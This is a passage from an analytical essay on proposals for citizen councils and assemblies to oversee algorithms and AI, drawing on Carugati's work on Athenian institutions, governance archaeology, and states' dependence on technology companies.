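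The most developed answer is in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* (2024) by Ugur Aytac, a political theorist at Utrecht University. He cites pages 53 to 57 of Carugati and Levi's book as a similar but brief proposal, and sets out to supply the missing detail. In his proposal, citizens would hold adversarial hearings, in which experts who disagree attack each other's assumptions. Lay members can't check the code, but they can notice when one side has no answer. They would also judge an algorithm by results they can observe, such as whether it makes false accusations equally often in different groups. He answers the objection that nobody can explain the most advanced algorithms by saying that company boards and regulators face the same problem, and that how much opacity to accept is a political choice.

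### Advice or binding power?

To "evaluate" an algorithm could mean publishing an opinion, which a company can ignore, or stopping the algorithm's use. A binding decision is harder to justify because voters cannot remove council members chosen by lottery. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has raised this objection to letting such bodies make policy.

Aytac's proposal gives citizens binding power, but over a narrower field than Carugati's. He would set up a separate Citizen Board of Governance for each of the largest social networks and search engines, covering only the algorithms that rank and recommend content. Each board would have 51 paid members chosen by stratified random sampling, which means drawing at random within groups such as age bands so that the board resembles the population. Members would serve three years, with a third replaced every year so that newcomers could learn from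 colleagues and not only from experts. A board could freeze an algorithm, veto a new one, or commission a replacement from a university or the company's own staff, but it would have to justify its decisions in public. Courts could check whether a decision concerned public communication and whether it violated free speech or anti-discrimination law, but not whether it was wise.

Aytac answers the legitimacy objection by pointing out that his boards would take power from private companies, which nobody elected either. That is a good answer for social media, but it does not work for the other half of Carugati's proposal, the algorithms used by government. A council whose decisions were binding there would overrule officials who answer, at least indirectly, to voters. The case for an advisory council is stronger in that area, perhaps with the agency required to reply.

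Aytac also limits each board to a single subject because he thinks several would overwhelm non-specialists. This is a reason against having one council judge every algorithm in government and industry, since its members would have to deal with bail, credit scores and medical diagnosis.

His design also has weaknesses. He admits that a sample of 51 people is far from ideal, and the same calculation as before gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. He would also have each of a country's ten largest parties appoint one member of the board's expert committee. In the United States, that would give eight of the ten places to parties that hardly anyone votes for.

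### Who chooses the members and the evidence?

Carugati's article suggests that industry might help select the council's members or the material they study. This is the weakest part of the proposal. The Athenian jury lotteries made bribery difficult, but a company that picks the evidence could influence the council without bribery. It could show the council the total number of errors in the jail program and leave out who suffers them.

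In Carugati's defence, companies hold most of the relevant information, so a council that refused to deal with them would know very little. The solution is probably to require companies to hand over records and have someone else, such as an independent auditor, decide which records the council needs. In Aytac's scheme, the expert committee oversees the lottery and the training, and campaign groups that collect enough signatures can send their own representatives to the hearings.

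*Deliberating the algorithmic future*, a paper on citizen juries, warns of another, subtler kind of capture, in which institutions absorb the juries into their existing top-down frameworks and the juries end up reaffirming the technology they were supposed to examine.

The same problem now affects outside evaluation of the most powerful AI models. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access to their systems like an employee's. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, reply that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the laboratories engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and national governments. Their aim is more specific than Carugati's.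 They think competing developers would slow down if each could trust the others to do so, and they want the assembly to be a witness that all sides find credible.

### The case against more participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation would meet no real demand for legitimacy, duplicate existing forms of governance, and use up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also thinks that the public overlooks moral problems, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate the call. He would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

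The objection about resources is weaker against a council chosen by lot, since only a few hundred people do the work. The objection that a council would duplicate existing oversight is more serious. A court that uses a program when deciding whom to detain already answers to higher courts and a legislature, and reforming those bodies may achieve more than adding another.

For social media, Aytac has the better argument. Politicians who controlled which posts people see could protect themselves from criticism, which he compares to a defendant choosing the jury. So the choice between a council and a better regulator depends partly on whether whoever controls the regulator has a stake in the result. In the continuing wider dispute, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common sceptical arguments in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that they consider initially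 plausible but mistaken.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Citizens' assemblies on AI have met in several countries. One met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the results. The centre, part of a Swiss technical university, ran it with the University of Geneva. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses of people aged 16 and over, balanced by sex and age, and 40 citizens took part. They made 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and meaningful human control.

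Forty people are too few to measure public opinion, because the margin of error is about 15 points. The organisers partly made up for this with a separate survey of 734 residents. The combination is sensible because a survey can show what the public thinks now, while a small group can show what people conclude after studying the subject.

The assembly's influence is much less certain. The EPFL AI Center calls the report a "compass" for policymakers and civil society, but neither is obliged to follow it. The members made general recommendations about AI, whereas Carugati's council would judge particular algorithms. The Swiss case therefore shows that citizens can produce proposals about AI, but it is only indirect evidence for her plan.

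A Belgian panel of 60 people chosen by lot worked in a similar way in 2024. In the report published by Missions Publiques, the members say they wrote and approved the text themselves, and that comments left out of the main text went into an annex. Including those comments helps guard against false consensus.

An assembly may have more effect if the body that has to act on its advice also commissioned it. Ireland could test this. A citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics was one of 85 recommendations in a parliamentary committee's first interim report there, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the recommendation in a second report on 9 June 2026, and its vice-chair called on the government to set one up, as his party, Fine Gael, announced in *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*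 (2026).

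## What has Carugati drawn from other past societies, and how far does it bear on AI?

Carugati's case for a citizen council relies on one ancient city. In the summer of 2021, she and Nathan Schneider, who teaches media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, began building a database of how other communities have governed themselves. The project, which they call governance archaeology, is meant to give institutional designers more examples to work from, and AI is a very small part of it.

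### Why Athens is too narrow

Carugati and Schneider (2023) set out the idea in *Governance Archaeology*, an essay in the journal *Daedalus*. They begin with eighteenth-century political thinkers, who looked back to Athens and Rome to remake their governments. The result was elected representatives in a nation-state, and most people who design institutions today still start from that model or define themselves against it. Carugati and Schneider consider this model a tiny part of human experience with self-government and think it is coping badly with problems such as climate change and pandemics.

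They also have a moral reason for looking beyond the usual canon, which leaves out peoples whom Europeans colonised, even where Europeans learned from them. Benjamin Franklin cited the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy to shame his fellow colonists into organising themselves, while calling its members "Ignorant Savages".

The database covers collective governance, which the two define as power-sharing, participatory decisions and rule enforcement by a community's own members. A society doesn't have to be democratic to qualify. A council inside an empire counts, and so do decisions made by a hunter-gatherer band.

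The database's basic entry is a community, with its place, period and approximate size. Each community has institutions, such as a particular court, and each institution uses mechanisms, such as juries or voting. Another field records shared values, such as solidarity or belief in the supernatural. Carugati and Schneider explain that a user can start from any field, so someone interested in juries could find the institutions that used them and then see how large the communities they belonged to were. When the essay appeared, the database held over 100 communities, about 450 institutions, 100 mechanisms and 30 cultural values.

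### Two ways to elect a chief

Two of the essay's examples show how much a label like "elected chief" can hide.

| | Tshiluba speakers of Kasai, Central Africa | Wyandot (Huron) people, North America |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the chief | A council of peers | Members of the clan |
| Tenure | A short mandate | A hereditary position |
| Obligations and limits | The chief had to pay his peers a substantial sum | Other clan chiefs in the village, elders and others checked the chief through a village council |

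A search for elected chiefs would return both communities, but the elections probably served different purposes. In Kasai, chiefs held office only briefly, so someone else soon had a turn, and the payment may have compensated the peers who had to wait. A Wyandot chief's position was hereditary, so the clan presumably chose among eligible relatives. Wyandot chiefs did not serve short terms, so other people in the village had to limit their power.

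Anyone thinking of copying the Kasai arrangement would need to know more, because the entry is consistent with several effects of the payment. It might have shared out the profits of office or kept poorer men from becoming chief. A chief who had paid heavily might also have tried to get the money back from the people he governed.

### What the catalogue can tell a designer

The main early finding is that collective governance appears in communities of many sizes, and often inside hierarchies. In the Kuba Kingdom of Central Africa, collective governance existed only in the villages, while nobles and kings ruled everything above them. In the Italian maritime republics, councils and assemblies checked the power of elites. Miners in Gold Rush California, a continent away from their government, made and enforced their own rules about mining claims. Large assemblies appear in the data almost as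 often as small councils.

Carugati and Schneider use these cases to argue against the belief that people are too selfish, ignorant or apathetic to govern themselves. The cases refute the strongest version of that belief, which is that collective governance cannot exist in large or unequal societies. They don't show that it is as common or as easy there as elsewhere. The researchers looked for collective governance and recorded it where they found it, so the database can't show how often communities of a given size managed it.

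The essay acknowledges other limits. Collective governance is not the same as good governance, and the essay criticises *The Dawn of Everything*, David Graeber and David Wengrow's popular history of human institutions, for conflating the two. Power-sharing has often masked subordination and manipulation. A village could govern itself but have no say over the empire it belonged to. Names can also mislead, because historians may have applied a word like "assembly" long afterwards. It is often very hard to establish what such a body actually did or whether people freely consented to it.

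A more basic problem for a designer is that the fields include no measure of results, such as whether people obeyed an institution's decisions or whether it did what its members wanted. A designer who finds twenty communities that chose officials by lot learns that this is possible, and may find a variant she would never have thought of. But she can't tell whether it usually worked, because she doesn't know how many other communities tried it and gave up. Elinor Ostrom, whose workshop Carugati once helped to run, studied communities that had failed to manage a shared resource as well as those that had succeeded, so she could suggest which rules made the difference.

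Carugati and Schneider don't claim to offer that kind of evidence. They say they are not trying to derive ideal institutions, and leave communities to decide which examples are useful. The catalogue is therefore a good source of ideas that still need to be tested.

### Borrowing without taking

Carugati and Schneider's last warning is about appropriation. Amelia Winger-Bearskin, a Haudenosaunee artist who took part in a residency the project organised, pointed out that the American colonists had adapted the idea of a confederation but left out the power that passed through the female line. The new United States then set out to conquer the people it had learned from. How much its founders borrowed is disputed, but Carugati and Schneider worry that a database of other people's institutions could repeat the pattern.

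Their answer is an attitude they call "ancestry", in which a designer treats the people who created an institution as political ancestors to whom she owes something. At a minimum, she should say where an idea came from. Living members of a tradition should have a right to help govern the data about their forebears, and in some cases they may be owed reparations. A descendant can also reject part of what she inherits.

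This ethic is sensible, but the rules for applying it are unfinished. Carugati and Schneider acknowledge that they have not settled what form these relationships should take, and that communities in the distant past cannot give or refuse permission. They want binding commitments where possible, but they don't explain who would speak for a tradition whose descendants disagree, or what would happen to a software company that ignored them.

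### The link to technology

The project has a practical connection to technology, but mainly to online communities. It grew out of the Metagovernance Project, a group of researchers and practitioners who design tools for governing such communities. One of these tools, CommunityRule, lets a group write and publish its basic rules on the web. Its designers saw that users, who include mutual-aid groups and open-source developers, needed more options than the usual sample bylaws. Carugati and Schneider hope the database will supply those options.

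The essay mentions algorithms in only one passage, near the end. Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot have helped to formulate climate policy, and Carugati and Schneider suggest that similar ones could govern "other complex systems, such as digital algorithms". This one-sentence suggestion repeats the idea of the citizen council. Athens is the only precedent they name, though they mention unspecified "less-known settings". The wider range of past societies has therefore not yet strengthened the case for the council. An example of sortition in a large and diverse society could do so, because it would help to answer the objection that Athens was too small and homogeneous to be a guide.

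In 2025 the project expanded under a new name. University of Colorado Boulder's *From Governance Archaeology to Governance Ecologies* explains that the team had covered too little of the Global South and wanted to learn from living communities as well as historical ones. Carugati's group at King's College London mainly catalogues the historical cases. Schneider's lab in Colorado collects the contemporary ones, which include Indigenous and small local communities, member-governed firms, and user-run online groups. The team plans to use the results in CommunityRule, in rethinking how cooperatives govern themselves, and in tools for handling disputes. It has not announced a project on AI.

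The change could fix some of the original database's problems. A researcher can ask living people what their council actually does, whether they think it works, and whether they want to be in the database. But members of a community may be reluctant to criticise it to a visitor, so their answers would not replace a measure of results.

### States that depend on companies

Carugati's other recent line of work is about information, and it is more relevant to the position of governments dealing with AI companies. Carugati presents it with Cyanne Loyle and Jessica Steinberg, political scientists who work on international affairs, in *The Sensitive Politics Of Information For Digital States*, a March 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*.

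They start from Max Weber's definition of the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence in a territory. A state needs information to use force, raise taxes and run public services. The three argue that modern states had a monopoly on this information too, through their bureaucracies, police and courts, and that digital technology has ended it. Private companies now hold much of the data and have the best tools for analysing it.

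A state can respond by building its own tools, but these tend to be less sophisticated than private ones, and a government with unchecked access to information may find it easier to repress people. It can instead depend on companies, which may give it better tools, but it can lose public trust when an algorithm makes mistakes or nobody can tell who is responsible. Ancient states also faced this choice. The Kingdom of Ur, in what is now Iraq, trained its own bureaucrats around 2000 BCE, while Athens left much of the same work to private citizens.

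The essay's clearest case is the dispute between the FBI and Apple after the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted information from an attacker's iPhone, but Apple refused to help, citing privacy, and a legal battle followed. The FBI eventually got the information, but only after it had publicly failed to get it from Apple and had to pay an Australian firm, Azimuth Security, to get into the phone.

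The claim about a lost monopoly is too strong. Banks, employers and telephone companies held records that governments wanted long before the internet, and digital records have made some states better informed. Carugati and colleagues themselves report that Ethiopia's revenue from value-added tax rose by 48 per cent as it digitised tax filing. The essay also has some careless errors, such as calling Janet Yellen president of the International Monetary Fund when she was US Treasury secretary. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that states now rely on companies for a lot of information they cannot easily collect themselves, which the San Bernardino case supports.

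AI is a minor topic in the essay, which mentions American agencies' efforts to build their own AI and briefly criticises COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Still, one can infer the argument's implications for a regulator that relies on AI companies for evidence. Those companies know the most about their systems but choose what to show, so the public has reason to doubt a favourable verdict. A regulator with its own testing team would reach more credible verdicts, but the team might lag behind the companies and would still need access to their models.

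Paying an independent auditor resembles the FBI's solution, but the FBI had the phone in its possession, whereas an auditor cannot lawfully break into an AI company's servers. The regulator therefore needs a legal power to demand records and enough skilled staff to notice when something is missing. A regulator that can neither bargain with companies nor compel them will see only what they choose to show it. Carugati and colleagues say more about bargaining than about compelling.

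### Work since 2023

Carugati does not appear to have published anything specifically about AI since the *Noema* essay. Another paper with Loyle and Steinberg on digital technologies and state capacity was still unpublished in 2024.

Two items on her staff profile at King's College London are less related to AI than they sound. She was one of seven academics who wrote evidence on deliberative democracy for a House of Lords committee, according to King's College London's *Academic team presents report to House of Lords committee* (2021). They recommended a nationwide citizens' convention on how the United Kingdom is governed, which shows that her interest in citizens' assemblies goes beyond algorithms. The other item is a conference on settling disputes with online juries and blockchains, which King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence hosted with Kleros, an organisation that works on such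 systems. The programme, King's College London's *Mechanism design for decentralised justice*, lists Carugati and Schneider on a panel about traditional law and other speakers in a separate session on AI.

Her recent historical papers are relevant to AI only by analogy, but some complicate her earlier arguments. In *Writing and the State*, Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan (2024) study what they call the first revolution in information technology, the invention of writing at Uruk in Mesopotamia around 3300 BCE. They compare 32 political communities between 3500 and 2900 BCE. Those that adopted writing put up more and larger government buildings and were more likely to have several levels of officials, but showed no gain in military capacity.

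Unlike the governance database, this study measures results, but they are hard to interpret. Writing spread mainly to places where religious elites governed, and most of its apparent effects vanish once the authors account for this. They think temple rulers needed written records to manage many people who were not their relatives. So writing may have strengthened these states, or a certain kind of state may have been both stronger and more likely to adopt writing. The comparison with AI is also limited because, as the authors mention, writing developed inside the state, whereas digital technology did not. They suggest that writing's origin inside the state may explain why resistance to it had little effect.

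In *Learning like a state*, Carugati and Pyzyk (2025) compare how Sparta, Athens and Macedon acquired and used new knowledge in the fourth century BCE. Athens was good at gradual improvement but avoided risky experiments, because its political system favoured small steps that the typical voter would accept. Macedon's king could fund experts and protect them from political interference. The paper's main example is the torsion catapult, which Athens adopted but did not help to pioneer. Carugati and Pyzyk conclude that democracies may be at a disadvantage in exploiting new technology, which raises an awkward question for the citizen council.

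In her book on Athens, Carugati treated this pull towards the typical voter's position as a strength of the courts. The later paper describes its disadvantage. A citizen council might be similarly cautious, which would be a drawback if the aim were to adopt AI quickly but could be an advantage if it were to prevent harm. The evidence for the disadvantage is thin, however. The authors judge the three states mostly by military success, and they admit that nobody knows whether Macedon used torsion catapults before it invaded Asia.

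The most recent paper, *Conflict and Growth in Classical Greece*, which Carugati and Arcenas (2026) presented at a conference in July, bears on the book's central claim. Using a new dataset of civil conflicts between 600 and 300 BCE, they find that Greek city-states suffered such conflict more than once a decade on average, yet had one of the longest periods of growth in the premodern world. They question the common view that growth requires political stability and secure property rights, a view close to the theory Harris attacked in his review of the book. Stability may still have helped Athens, but if other Greek cities prospered without much of it, Athenian growth is weaker evidence that the constitution worked.
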